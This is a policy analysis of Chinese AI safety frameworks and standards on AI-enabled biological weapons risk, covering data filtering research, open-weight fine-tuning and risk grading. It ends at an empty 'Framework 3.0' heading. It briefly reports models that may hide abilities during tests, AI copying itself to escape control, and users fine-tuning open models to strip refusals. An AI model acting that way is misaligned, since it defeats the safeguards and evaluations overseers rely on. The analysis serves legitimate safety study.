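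The wording may also have reached TC260 indirectly. The order attracted a great deal of attention, so a drafter could have taken the phrases from a Chinese summary, a research paper or a company's safety policy. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 government and company AI documents from the two countries, collected in April 2024, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. The examples they highlight, such as transparency and reliability, have little to do with weapons, and similar concerns do not explain near-identical sentences. But their findings make it plausible that ideas and phrases were moving between the two countries by several routes.

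The passage probably derives from the order, directly or through another text, but no statement from the drafters confirms this, and the similarity is weak evidence about policy. The passage adds missiles to the order's list and drops radiological weapons, which brings the list into line with Chinese export controls. It also omits the order's third example, a model that evades human control by deception. TC260 covered loss of control under "ethical risks", in different words, with references to AI that copies itself or becomes self-aware.

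The larger difference is that the US order used the words as part of its definition of a dual-use model, and developers of models that met the definition had duties. A model counted as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting the dangerous abilities. The Framework's passage is about misuse, and it sets no automatic consequences for a model that has the ability it describes.

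The White House required companies developing such models to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system behave dangerously. Until NIST issued guidance on these tests, companies had to report any results on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, though this did not require them to run such tests.

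The order also set provisional reporting thresholds, which applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The second threshold was a thousand times lower, so it could cover a specialised biological model far smaller than a leading chatbot. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. For about four months before that, China and the United States both had official texts describing this risk in nearly the same words, but only the American text imposed obligations.

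### The measures against the risk

Framework 1.0 has five recommendations that could reduce the weapons risk, spread over three sections.

The most specific provision is section 4.1.2(c), which says developers should select training data strictly to exclude "sensitive data in high-risk fields" such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The reasoning is that a model is less able to explain something that was not in its training data. Sensitive data in these fields is the only subject matter that TC260 wanted developers to exclude from training data entirely, whereas sensitive personal information may be included if the developer follows the relevant rules.

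How much this would exclude depends on the word "sensitive", which TC260 did not define. It could mean only secret or restricted material, such as records from a weapons programme. Few AI companies have such material, so the measure would have little effect. The word could also include published research on dangerous pathogens. Removing that research would probably make a model less useful for developing weapons, but also for developing vaccines. TC260 set no limit that a developer could check, whereas TC260-003 requires providers to reject any data source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy.

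*China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, says that such data "must not be used" in training, but the official English text uses only "should". Users can also put back some of what the developer removes by pasting a scientific paper into a conversation, connecting the model to a search tool, or training an open-weight model further on the missing material.

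Section 4.2.2(a) recommends that providers restrict a system to what its users need, remove features that people might abuse, and refuse services outside the preset scope. This works well for narrow products. A bank can limit its customer assistant to discussing loans, so it would not answer a question about growing bacteria. But the preset scope of a general chatbot covers almost every subject, including biology, so the provider would still have to decide which biological questions to refuse.

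Under section 4.2.2(b), providers should get better at tracing the end use of their systems, to prevent uses such as the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. Tracing is fairly easy when, as with end-use guarantees in export control, the customer is a business with a contract and a stated purpose. It is harder with members of the public, because they don't have to explain their questions and a provider would have to infer their purpose from what they type, and it is close to impossible with open-weight models.

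Some of the advice to service providers in section 6.2 would support tracing. Providers should include in their contracts a right to end the service early if they detect misuse, and promptly report safety incidents to the authorities. The advice to ordinary users in section 6.4 does not help with tracing, because it only covers protecting themselves, for example by reading the terms of service and not entering sensitive information.

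The second of the two sentences in Section 4.1.2(f) recommends that companies follow export control requirements when they provide AI models and algorithms abroad. This creates no new duty, since export controls already bind companies, but it shows that TC260 thought those controls could apply to models even before the State Council's broader regulation on dual-use exports took effect that December. TC260 did not say which models would need a licence.

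Section 5.1 contains the closest thing in Framework 1.0 to a capability threshold. It proposes that China register AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems used in particular industries, and require them to have safety protection from design to maintenance. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold, and it is unclear whether "computing capacity" means the computing power used to train a system, as in the US order, or the system's performance.

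DLA Piper reads this as a proposal for future rules that would require the authorities to assess and approve systems before they went on the market only if they were above the threshold or in the chosen industries. In the firm's view, the rules then in force strictly required this of all AI systems. If so, the change would focus official attention on powerful models and ease the burden on everyone else. The firm's reading goes a little beyond the text, since TC260 wrote of registration, not approval. A single threshold could also miss small models trained on biological data, unless biotechnology were one of the chosen industries. The White House had avoided that problem by setting a second, lower threshold for such models.

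### Following the weapons risk through the closing table

TC260 ended the Framework with a table that matches each risk to technical measures. An employee checking what her company should do about weapons would read section 3.2.2(c) and then look up "Risks of misuse of dual-use items and technologies" in the table. The first row below shows that entry, and the other rows show entries she would have no particular reason to consult.

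| Risk in the closing table | Measures listed | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of dual-use items and technologies | 4.2.2(a), (b) | Limiting services; tracing end use |
| Illegal and criminal activities | 4.2.2(a), (b) | The same two measures |
| Traditional economic and social security risks | 4.2.2(b) | Tracing end use |
| Improper content and poisoning in training data | 4.1.2(b) to (f) | Includes excluding weapons data and complying with export controls |
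| Data leakage | 4.1.2(c), (d) | Excluding weapons data; managing personal and important data |

She would find two measures, the same two that TC260 listed for gambling and drugs. The table also links all the risks from AI applications to general policies, including the tiered management proposed in section 5.1, but most of these policies are tasks for the government. She would miss the training-data exclusion, which names biological weapons, and the reference to export controls, because TC260 listed both under risks from data. If a different team at her company handled training data, the two teams might never coordinate their work on weapons.

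This arrangement may make sense because the table separates flaws in the technology from harmful uses of it, and training data is part of the technology. The link to data leakage suggests that TC260 was partly worried about a model revealing secrets, which supports the narrow reading of "sensitive data".

But some of the table's matches are hard to explain. The entry on economic and social risks covers problems such as failures in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, yet the only measure listed for it is 4.2.2(b), on tracing end use to prevent the manufacture of weapons. Tracing end use would not prevent these failures. TC260 probably put the table together quickly, and the missing link between weapons and training data may be an oversight. Developers would do better to read all of section 4 and use the table as a rough index.

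### No test of biological capability

Section 6.1 of Framework 1.0 advises developers to run regular safety and security tests. They should define the aims and scope beforehand and build varied test sets "covering all kinds of application scenarios". They may test by hand, automatically or both, and should use methods such as sandbox simulations, which run a system in an isolated environment. Afterwards they should write a detailed report with proposals for improvement.

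A company could use this advice to justify a serious programme of biological testing, but it could also follow all of the advice without asking a single question about biology, because TC260 left the scope to the developer. The Framework does not list dangerous abilities to test for, include a comparison with what a person could do without AI, or specify a result that should delay a release. Section 5.1 proposes a testing system based on risk levels, but the Framework does not define them. TC260 sorted risks by kind and not by severity, as DLA Piper points out, so help with a biological weapon has the same formal standing as a biased answer.

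AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, welcomed the Framework's "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" but found that its technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at those risks. That is a fair judgement, although two of the measures mention biological weapons by name. They try to keep the model away from weapons by controlling what goes into it and who uses it, but following them would not show a developer how much the finished model could help someone make such weapons.

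## The 2025 revision of the Framework

TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, and it remained the latest version for a year. The revised passage on weapons has a new heading, identifies different people as the danger, and explains how AI models acquire weapons knowledge. As in 2024, the main remedy is for developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. An experiment published a month before the release suggests that this can work well to limit the knowledge stored in a model, but not its use of information supplied in a prompt.

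Jiang reports that in the preface, TC260 attributed the update to breakthroughs "beyond expectation". It cited reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and small but capable open models that are cheap to run. Both could affect biological weapons risk. A reasoning model might help with a problem that no single document in its training data solves, and a developer cannot supervise an open model that runs on someone else's computer.

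The structure changed too. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, TC260 added a third category of risk, for the wider effects of AI on jobs, energy use, education and the like. It also arranged its safety advice by stage of a system's life instead of by audience. (Geopolitechs attributes all three categories to version 1.0, but the official text of 2024 has only two.)

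Chinese press summaries place weapons in different parts of this scheme. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, lists "potential weaponization" under broader societal risks, alongside disinformation and crime. Jiang treats it as a direct real-world threat and describes the new category separately. Jiang's account is closer to the 2024 arrangement, so the weapons passage probably stayed among the risks from using AI.

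### The two weapons passages side by side

The left column of the table uses TC260's official 2024 English text. In the right column, the heading follows Sheehan and Singer's quotation, and the rest follows Jiang.

| Element | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Risks of misuse of dual-use items and technologies" | "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons" |
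| Where the danger comes from | "Improper use or abuse" of AI | Broad training data that may include basic weapons knowledge; retrieval-augmented generation |
| Who might misuse AI | "Non-experts" | "Extremists or terrorists" |
| What AI does for them | Greatly reduces the skills they need | Helps them acquire know-how |
| Steps towards a weapon | "Design, synthesize, acquire, and use" | "Design, manufacture, synthesize and use" |
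| What is at stake | National security, economic security and public health security | "Existing control regimes", and peace and security in all regions |

Between 2024 and 2025, TC260's concern shifted from people who lacked skill to people with bad motives. The new passage covers a terrorist group that includes a trained biologist, which the old one did not. It no longer covers an amateur who causes an outbreak by accident, or a poisoner with a private grudge, whom the Biosecurity Law's definition of bioterrorism also excludes.

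The change also gives developers less to measure. A company can test how much its model helps volunteers without laboratory training, but it cannot run the same test with terrorists. The phrase about "greatly reducing the capability requirements" implied a comparison between what people could do with and without AI. The 2025 passage, as Jiang quotes it, has no such comparison, so it seems to cover even a model that gives an extremist no uplift.

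Small differences in the English are weak evidence of what TC260 meant. Jiang translates one phrase as "extremists or terrorists", while Sheehan and Singer translate it as "extremist groups and terrorists", so the translations don't show whether TC260 had lone individuals in mind.

The list of steps changed, perhaps by accident. In 2024 "acquire" referred to weapons, but in Jiang's version of the new passage it refers to know-how, and "manufacture" replaces it in the list. The old wording more naturally covered help with buying a restricted material. The heading includes missiles, but the sentences Jiang quotes mention only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This is more likely to be loose drafting than a decision to leave missiles out, because TC260 kept them in the measure on training data.

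The quoted passage also does not mention public health. It refers instead to "existing control regimes", which probably means the treaties and export licences that limit the spread of weapons. China's export rules make the concern easy to understand, because a chatbot that explained a listed technology to anyone who asked would make the licence for sharing it pointless. The language is unusually diplomatic for a document that, in Sheehan and Singer's judgement, TC260 wrote mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers.

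The 2025 revision keeps little of the 2024 version's resemblance to the 2023 US executive order. It drops the references to non-experts and to the three interests at stake, along with the exact list of steps. Wherever the 2024 wording came from, TC260 had written its own account of the risk by 2025.

### Control over knowledge, not over the AI

In the new heading, TC260 uses "loss of control" to mean the spread of weapons knowledge and abilities to people who should not have them. In most English-language writing on AI safety, the phrase means that an AI system escapes the people who are supposed to direct it. A chatbot that never acted on its own and stopped whenever its operator told it to could still cause the kind of loss of control TC260 means by answering every question in full.

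Elsewhere in the document, TC260 dealt with AI escaping human control. Jiang quotes a passage on systems that make sudden "leaps" in intelligence, copy themselves and compete with humanity for control. That danger also motivates a new governance principle, "prevent loss of control", and an appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) treats the two dangers as distinct routes to a catastrophe: people obtaining dangerous knowledge, and an AI gathering resources and power for itself.

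Press coverage has blurred this distinction. Jiang's article puts the weapons passage under the subheading "Preventing loss of control", right after the new principle, and presents it as reflecting the same concern. Someone who had read only the article could reasonably conclude that the principle was partly about weapons, or that the weapons passage was about AI seizing them.

Jiang reports that the training data TC260 worried about may include "foundational knowledge" of these weapons. Much of that knowledge is in libraries and was never controlled, so it is still odd for the heading to describe a loss of control. The heading makes more sense if the emphasis is on "capabilities". Scattered facts are of limited use to someone who can't find, understand and combine them, and a model may do some of this for them. On this reading, TC260 was still concerned with uplift, although it dropped the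 words that came closest to describing it.

### Open-weight models

Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open-weight models. The government has generally supported such models, and Chinese developers release many of them. TC260 warned that flaws in a base model can spread to every product built on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

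The danger from flaws was only partly new, because section 3.2.1(e) of Framework 1.0 already covered security flaws that pass from a foundation model to the models built on it, though it did not mention open weights. The main addition was the danger from criminals, which is also more relevant to biological weapons because someone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

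But TC260's countermeasure addresses only the security flaws. It recommended a stronger assessment of how they spread from foundation models and open-source models, a recommendation that Sheehan and Singer find "unsatisfying". An open-weight model with no security flaws could still help someone learn to make a weapon. The wording that Sheehan and Singer quote also concerns criminals in general, and they report no measure specifically for open-weight models and weapons.

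This leaves a large gap, because most of the Framework's other measures need a provider to carry them out, and a downloaded model has none. Only the measures the developer took before release still apply, so open-weight models depend much more than hosted ones on the exclusion of training data.

### Ethics in biology and emergency shutdown

Framework 2.0 also mentions biology outside the weapons passage. In Sheehan and Singer's paraphrase, AI brings new ethical risks to sensitive fields such as biology and genetics as biological information becomes easier to obtain. They discuss this alongside AI's effects on jobs and learning, separately from weapons. The risk seems to concern scientific research, for example researchers using AI to plan an experiment that an ethics committee would not have approved.

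A practical drawback of the separation is that the same information about a virus could help a careless scientist or a terrorist, and a company may not know which of them is asking. China's ethics review system does not solve this, because it covers only planned research.

TC260 proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" that operators could use in "extreme situations". Sheehan and Singer describe these as a response to AI that escapes human control. Geopolitechs also mentions version rollback, which lets a developer restore an earlier version of a model.

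These tools would also be of some use against biological misuse. If a company found that its latest model gave far more help with dangerous pathogens than the previous one, it could restore the old version the same day and keep the service open while it worked on the problem. But the company would have to notice the problem first, and it could not take back answers the new model had already given or recall copies of any parameters it had published.

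### Five levels of risk, and where biology fits

Framework 2.0 sets out the risk levels that Framework 1.0 left undefined. According to SESEC, there are five: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on three factors:

- the level of intelligence of the system;
- the nature of the application, meaning what people use the system for;
- the scale of the application.

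Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 intended regulators to adapt the scheme to their own sectors, and it soon began work on a separate grading standard.

Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 assigned biological misuse to any of the five levels. A developer cannot assume that help with a biological weapon would be classed as "extremely serious", even though that would be the obvious level. The three factors describe a system and its use, and none directly measures how much harm misuse could cause.

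A regulator who applied the factors mechanically could give the less dangerous of two systems the higher risk grade. For example, a shopping assistant with 200 million users would be graded higher on scale than a biological design tool with 300 users, although one malicious user of the design tool might be enough for an attack. The shopping assistant may also be graded higher on intelligence, because it can hold a conversation on many subjects while the design tool only predicts how proteins behave. Only the nature of the application would raise the design tool's grade, and only if the regulator considered how the tool could be misused as well as its stated purpose of medical research.

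A leading general chatbot would probably get a high grade because it is intelligent and widely used, whether or not it could provide information about pathogens. The grade would therefore not help the provider decide which biological safeguards to add. Under a capability threshold, by contrast, a developer tests a model for a particular dangerous ability and adds particular protections if the model has it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require such tests and thresholds. They find that China's existing measures mostly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophic risks.

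The grading could still be useful. Regulators can now use it to rank help with a weapon as more serious than a biased answer, and a health or science ministry could adapt the scheme to give a high grade to any system with advanced biological abilities. The ministry would need a way to measure those abilities. TC260 also called for an "AI safety assessment system", but Sheehan and Singer point out that the science of measuring AI risks is still immature, in China and elsewhere.

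### The main remedy: leaving weapons data out of training

Under Framework 2.0, developers should exclude sensitive data "in high-risk fields such as nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons and missiles". This wording, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer, is identical to that in section 4.1.2(c) of Framework 1.0, but the measure's place in the document may have changed. The closing table of the 2024 version did not link the measure to the weapons risk. Sheehan and Singer describe it as one of the countermeasures to that risk, which suggests that TC260 corrected this omission.

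The old measure fits poorly with the new explanation of the risk. TC260 now accepts that broad training data may carry basic knowledge of these weapons, and Sheehan and Singer read this as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use material. The measure can address that risk only on the broad reading of "sensitive data", which includes some published science. The important questions are then whether developers can remove such material at scale, whether removing it makes a model safer, and what else the model loses.

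O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Deep Ignorance*. The team came from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models had the same design, but one learned from all the data, while others learned from data without documents related to biological threats.

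The filter had up to two stages. The team used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 specialist documents, and searched all the training data for them. More than 90 percent of documents passed this check. If a document contained two or more of the terms, the filter either removed it or sent it to a small classifier, a model trained to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology and other text. The classifier added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training, so the extra computing is not a good reason for a large developer to skip this step.

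The strictest version of the filter, which used the word list alone, removed 8.42 percent of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36 percent from a shorter final phase with more scientific material. When the classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase, it cleared nearly half of them, and the share removed fell to 4.96 percent.

The team tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that uses harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The test is easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, while random guessing would score 25 percent. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options together.

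They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a technique applied after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. This technique is unrelated to the emergency circuit breakers in the Framework. The table summarises the results.

| Situation | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Harder test, options not shown together | About the same as random guessing | Slightly weaker protection than filtering |
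| Multiple-choice test | Less knowledge than the unfiltered model | Better protection than filtering |
| Further training on harmless text | Protection unchanged | Protection quickly lost |
| Further training on biological-threat text | Substantial protection after 10,000 steps | Protection lost far sooner |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Model uses it | Model often fails to use it |
| Further training and answer supplied | Protection fails | Protection fails |

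The results on further training matter most for open-weight models. According to O'Brien and colleagues, users can consistently undo existing safeguards with a few hundred steps of training or fewer. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. A model that has only learned to refuse still has the knowledge, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject almost from the beginning.

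However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised processors and used text amounting to less than 0.1 percent of the models' original training data. A well-funded group could do much more. The experiment shows that filtering makes the knowledge harder to restore, but not that it makes the knowledge impossible to restore.

The models were also small, and their developers did not try to make them competitive. The unfiltered one scored only about 50 percent on the full public test. The experiment cannot rule out that a much larger model could work out some of the missing facts from the chemistry and biology that remained in its training data. A test of facts also does not measure whether someone could make a weapon. Because the filter worked on text, the results provide little evidence about design tools trained on genetic sequences.

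Timing is also a difficulty for Chinese developers. A company has to filter before it trains, so it cannot use this method on models it has already released, and a company that builds on someone else's model inherits that developer's choices. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering text in many languages is also hard. A Chinese developer would need good term lists in at least Chinese and English.

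A regulator would also find it difficult to check compliance. Several leading developers have said publicly that they filter their data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. A Chinese company could make a similarly vague claim to have followed the Framework. A later standard could call for the kinds of figures that O'Brien and colleagues published, such as the share of documents removed and the model's score after filtering.

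### When the model can look things up

O'Brien and colleagues also gave their models an open-book test. An AI model wrote a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models lacked the relevant knowledge, but they could understand the abstracts and did well when the prompt included them.

This is very close to the danger that TC260 described. Framework 2.0 names both training data and retrieval-augmented generation as sources of the weapons risk, but its main remedy covers only training data. To address both, a developer would also have to control what the model can retrieve, for example by blocking certain sources or checking retrieved documents before they reach the model.

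O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous document, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little uplift. This is a fair point about simple questions, but it is weaker where the user needs help to understand a document or combine many of them. The open-book test cannot settle how much a model would help with those tasks, because its questions were deliberately trivial for anyone who had the right abstract.

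Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave some added protection, and models with both tended not to answer even when given the abstract. But every defence failed when the team first trained the models further on relevant text and then supplied the abstract. Anyone with an open-weight model can do both. The team also tried to go beyond filtering by teaching models false information about biological threats, but found no convincing benefit.

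### The cost for legitimate biology

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering caused no apparent net loss of general ability across tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge of 53 subjects outside biology. They tested high-school and college biology separately, to check that the models kept ordinary knowledge of the subject.

That check left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap so much with the material the team wanted to remove. This was reasonable for a safety experiment, but these are also the fields where the loss would most affect vaccine developers and public health laboratories. The results are therefore reassuring for school pupils and programmers, but provide almost no evidence about how the removal would affect virologists.

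Judging by the classifier figures, a company that used only a word list would discard nearly twice as many documents from the scientific phase as one that also used the classifier. The word list is cheaper and easier to defend to an inspector, and TC260's instruction to select data "strictly" favours it. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much. A Chinese developer that did the same might end up with a model that is safe to publish but of little use to an infectious disease hospital.

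Retrieval may reduce this drawback. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the dual-use material and then give trusted users access to a separate database of it. A virologist at a registered institute would get full answers that an anonymous member of the public would not. This would suit a country that already licenses work with dangerous pathogens. However, it would work only for hosted models, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to any documents they like.

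## Chinese AI standards that followed, 2025 to 2026

There is little sign that Chinese standards bodies have turned the first Framework's language on biological weapons into requirements. The AI standards they have finished since then cover matters such as labels on AI-generated content, and the two mandatory standards in preparation in 2026 cover AI agents and human-like chatbots. Framework 2.0, which is only guidance, is the most recent Chinese AI document with a confirmed passage on biological weapons.

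### The plan of January 2025

In January 2025 TC260 released a draft plan, the AI Safety Standards System (V1.0). Sheehan and Singer describe it as a map of the existing and future technical standards that China would need to carry out Framework 1.0. The plan places no duty on developers, but it matters because a topic it lists is much more likely to get a drafting team than one it omits.

No planned standard on biological or chemical misuse has been confirmed, and Framework 1.0 offered little basis for one. Its closing table listed two measures against the weapons risk, limiting services and tracing end use. A standard on either would probably be general, with weapons as one example at most. The exclusion of sensitive weapons data is more specific and would fit best in a standard on training data, but TC260 would first have had to define "sensitive".

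Labelling was a much easier place to start because an inspector can check an image or its file data for a label, but can't check a chatbot for biological weapons risk in the same way.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, discusses this difficulty in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), its report on AI safety governance in industry. CAICT argues that organisations using AI struggle to assess its impact, partly because they cannot easily calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI for biochemical weapons. It also finds that Chinese industry has not agreed on methods, data sets or measures for testing the safety of large models, so results from different institutions are hard to compare.

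The second problem is more serious for a standards committee. The committee can write a standard without knowing the probability of an attack, just as engineers can design a crash test without knowing how likely a crash is. The standard could require developers to measure how much a model helps volunteers with a harmless stand-in task. But the committee would need an agreed test, and according to CAICT, there wasn't one.

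The Chinese test programme that CAICT describes, a safety benchmark run by China's AI Industry Alliance, covers content, data and ethics, not biological weapons. CAICT's examples on dangerous capabilities are all foreign. It cites OpenAI's risk levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and a proposal by the British research organisation Apollo Research to disguise tests as routine tasks so that a model reveals abilities it might otherwise hide. CAICT evidently thinks Chinese companies should know these methods. It presents them as good practice but proposes no pass mark for biology.

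CAICT's advice on training data is also less specific than the Framework's. CAICT recommends that developers avoid illegal or ethically risky sources and remove content such as violence, discrimination and sensitive information. It does not repeat TC260's instruction to exclude weapons data, so a company that followed only CAICT's advice could reasonably overlook that measure.

In addition to TC260's plan, a July 2025 guide from a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology sets out how to build a system of AI safety standards for the sectors the ministry oversees. CAICT is leading work on a related industry standard for how organisations should manage the risks of AI systems. A requirement on biological misuse could therefore come from the ministry's standards work, but it would apply more narrowly than a national standard unless other regulators adopted it.

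### The national standard on generative AI services

GB/T 45654-2025 is a national standard developed from TC260-003, the February 2024 technical document that mentions biological weapons in one sentence. Regulators are more likely to rely on the new standard because national standards rank above technical documents.

That history does not show whether the sentence was kept. TC260 had already softened other provisions in its May 2024 draft. It could easily have dropped the sentence about long-term risks or kept it without harm, since no assessment depended on it.

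Anyone who wants to cite the standard as a biological safeguard should check three parts of its official text:

- the general provisions, where TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks;
- the appendix of risks, which decided what an assessor counted as a bad answer;
- the rules on which risks the bank of questions for refusal must cover.

The list of risks in the appendix matters most. If the national standard includes the sentence but doesn't list weapons as a risk, then, as under TC260-003, providers should be concerned about biological weapons but need not test for them.

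If the standard added weapons to the list but kept TC260-003's single pass mark for all subjects, a model could pass while failing every weapons question. A separate pass mark for weapons would prevent this. With 50 weapons questions and a required success rate of 95 percent, a model could fail no more than two. Assessors would also need biologists to write and mark the questions.

Even a well-designed set of questions would test only whether the finished service refuses or avoids dangerous answers, which is narrower than testing for uplift. It would not show what the underlying model could do once a user had removed its safeguards. The results would therefore be useful for a hosted chatbot but could be badly misleading for an open-weight model.

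### The standard on grading AI applications

In September 2025, TC260 sought drafters for the grading standard, whose English title SESEC gives as *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report a draft text or a weapons criterion.

A year later, TC260 was still setting out the grading principles in an appendix to Framework 3.0, and the main text kept the three grading factors from Framework 2.0. This suggests that the formal standard was not yet ready, though TC260 might also have finished it and kept the principles in the Framework.

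The word "application" in the title could be a problem for biological risk, because a standard for applications may leave the underlying model ungraded. Suppose three companies use the same model, one for a bank's customer assistant, another for a homework tutor, and the third for an unrestricted chat service for scientists. A standard for applications could give the three products different grades, and it should, because the bank can limit its assistant to banking. But the model's knowledge of pathogens is the same in all three, and a user who breaks through the bank's restrictions can reach it. If nobody grades the model, each company may assume that another has checked it.

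TC260 could address this by adding the underlying model's abilities to the grading criteria. Any product built on a model with advanced biological abilities would then start at a higher grade, and its provider would have to show that the product's restrictions worked before the grade could be lowered. This would require a test of the model's biological abilities, which again depends on agreement on what that test should be.

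The grading has become more important since 2025. According to a second CCTV News report on Framework 3.0, the new version puts more weight on matching safeguards to the level of risk. If the grading criteria leave out biological misuse, a dangerous tool could be graded low and would then get light safeguards.

OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, describes the intended system, in which the Framework leads to national standards, these lead to detailed rules for each industry, and companies then grade their own products. (It treats the five risk levels as new in version 3.0, but SESEC had already listed them in its account of version 2.0.) Under this system, an industry's rules could still add a weapons criterion that the national standard lacks. The health or science authorities would be the obvious choice to write it for specialised biological tools, but it is much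 less clear who would write it for a general chatbot, which belongs to no single industry.

### Drafts on agents and applications in 2026

In January 2026, TC260's secretariat released a draft practice guide on the security of AI applications for comment. Practice guides are technical documents, so this one would rank below a national standard. *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026) lists an unusually broad group of drafters. Alongside Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and the usual cybersecurity bodies, it includes the statistics and information centre of the National Health Commission and a data centre of the emergency management ministry. A health body would have helped with TC260-003, but this centre specialises in health information, not pathogens, and its presence is poor evidence that the guide deals with weapons.

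In the spring TC260 set up a separate working group for AI, WG9. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that the group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which has published a voluntary framework for frontier AI risks. TC260 now has a suitable group, and a chair who knows the subject, if it wants to write a standard on dangerous capabilities.

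The group's early agenda does not show that it has started this work. At its first meeting it discussed an overall plan for AI security standards, eight proposals for new projects and five standards already under development. SESEC describes two mandatory standards from that meeting in some detail, and neither description includes a weapons criterion. These descriptions summarize long technical texts, so they could omit a short reference to weapons, but they would be less likely to omit a required biological test.

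One of the two covers human-like services, such as companion chatbots, and has little connection with biological weapons. It has a basic and an enhanced level of protection. Debates about it concern issues such as emotional over-reliance, children and the deletion of a chatbot's memories. WG9's leaders expect it to be approved in April 2027.

The standard on AI agents is more relevant. The CAC proposed it, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company, is leading the drafting. It would cover agents from design to maintenance, whether they run on phones, on computers or in the cloud. According to SESEC, it would include rules on identity, permissions, the use of tools, human intervention in high-risk operations, record-keeping and emergency shutdown. Some participants object that the technology is immature and that "intelligent agent" still has no clear definition, so the final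 standard could be narrower.

Most of these rules protect people from an agent that goes wrong. They would do much less against a user who wants the agent to do harm. For example, a user who wants a biological weapon might ask an agent to read the scientific literature, run a biological design tool and order material from a supplier. A rule on high-risk operations might make the agent ask for permission before placing the order, but that same user would be the one giving permission.

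Other parts of the standard would help a little more. Records of what the agent did could be valuable to investigators, and limits on tools could keep an ordinary consumer agent away from specialised biological software. Emergency shutdown would let a provider stop an agent it had caught assisting an attack. All of these measures depend on the provider being able to recognise dangerous biology.

A separate proposal on how agents handle data goes further. According to SESEC, it would require two people to verify an action, where necessary, in high-impact settings such as critical infrastructure, government bodies or automated high-risk operations. This would make it harder for an attacker to act alone. An automated biology laboratory might count as a high-risk operation, but SESEC doesn't list it.

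Chinese bodies outside TC260 have put a similar emphasis in their policy on agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. The policy is about an agent's actions, whereas TC260 had used "loss of control" in 2025 for the spread of weapons knowledge. Giving users the final decision can make that spread worse if the user is malicious.

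China has also issued guidance on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, which OhmyNews mentions. Giving each agent an identity could help a DNA supplier or a laboratory trace an automated order to a person, but it would not show whether the order was dangerous.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law is the only binding text in this group that refers to AI and is in force. The legislature passed amendments in October 2025 that took effect on 1 January 2026. The AI provision calls in general terms for better ethics rules and supervision, but specifies no biological tests or thresholds for developers.

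Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* presents the changes as combining support for AI with wider enforcement. Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* (2025) reports higher maximum penalties, but adds that the CAC often interviews companies before imposing a formal penalty, giving them a chance to fix problems. A chatbot provider with weak biological safeguards would therefore probably get a warning first, if the CAC acted at all. The higher maximum penalties do not create a new offence of giving dangerous biological advice.

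The provision may matter more as a basis for later rules. If the CAC wanted to require biological tests of the most capable models, it could cite the law's call for risk monitoring and leave the details to a standard. That would be quicker than amending the Biosecurity Law. So far there is no confirmed sign that the CAC intends to require such tests.

### Framework 3.0

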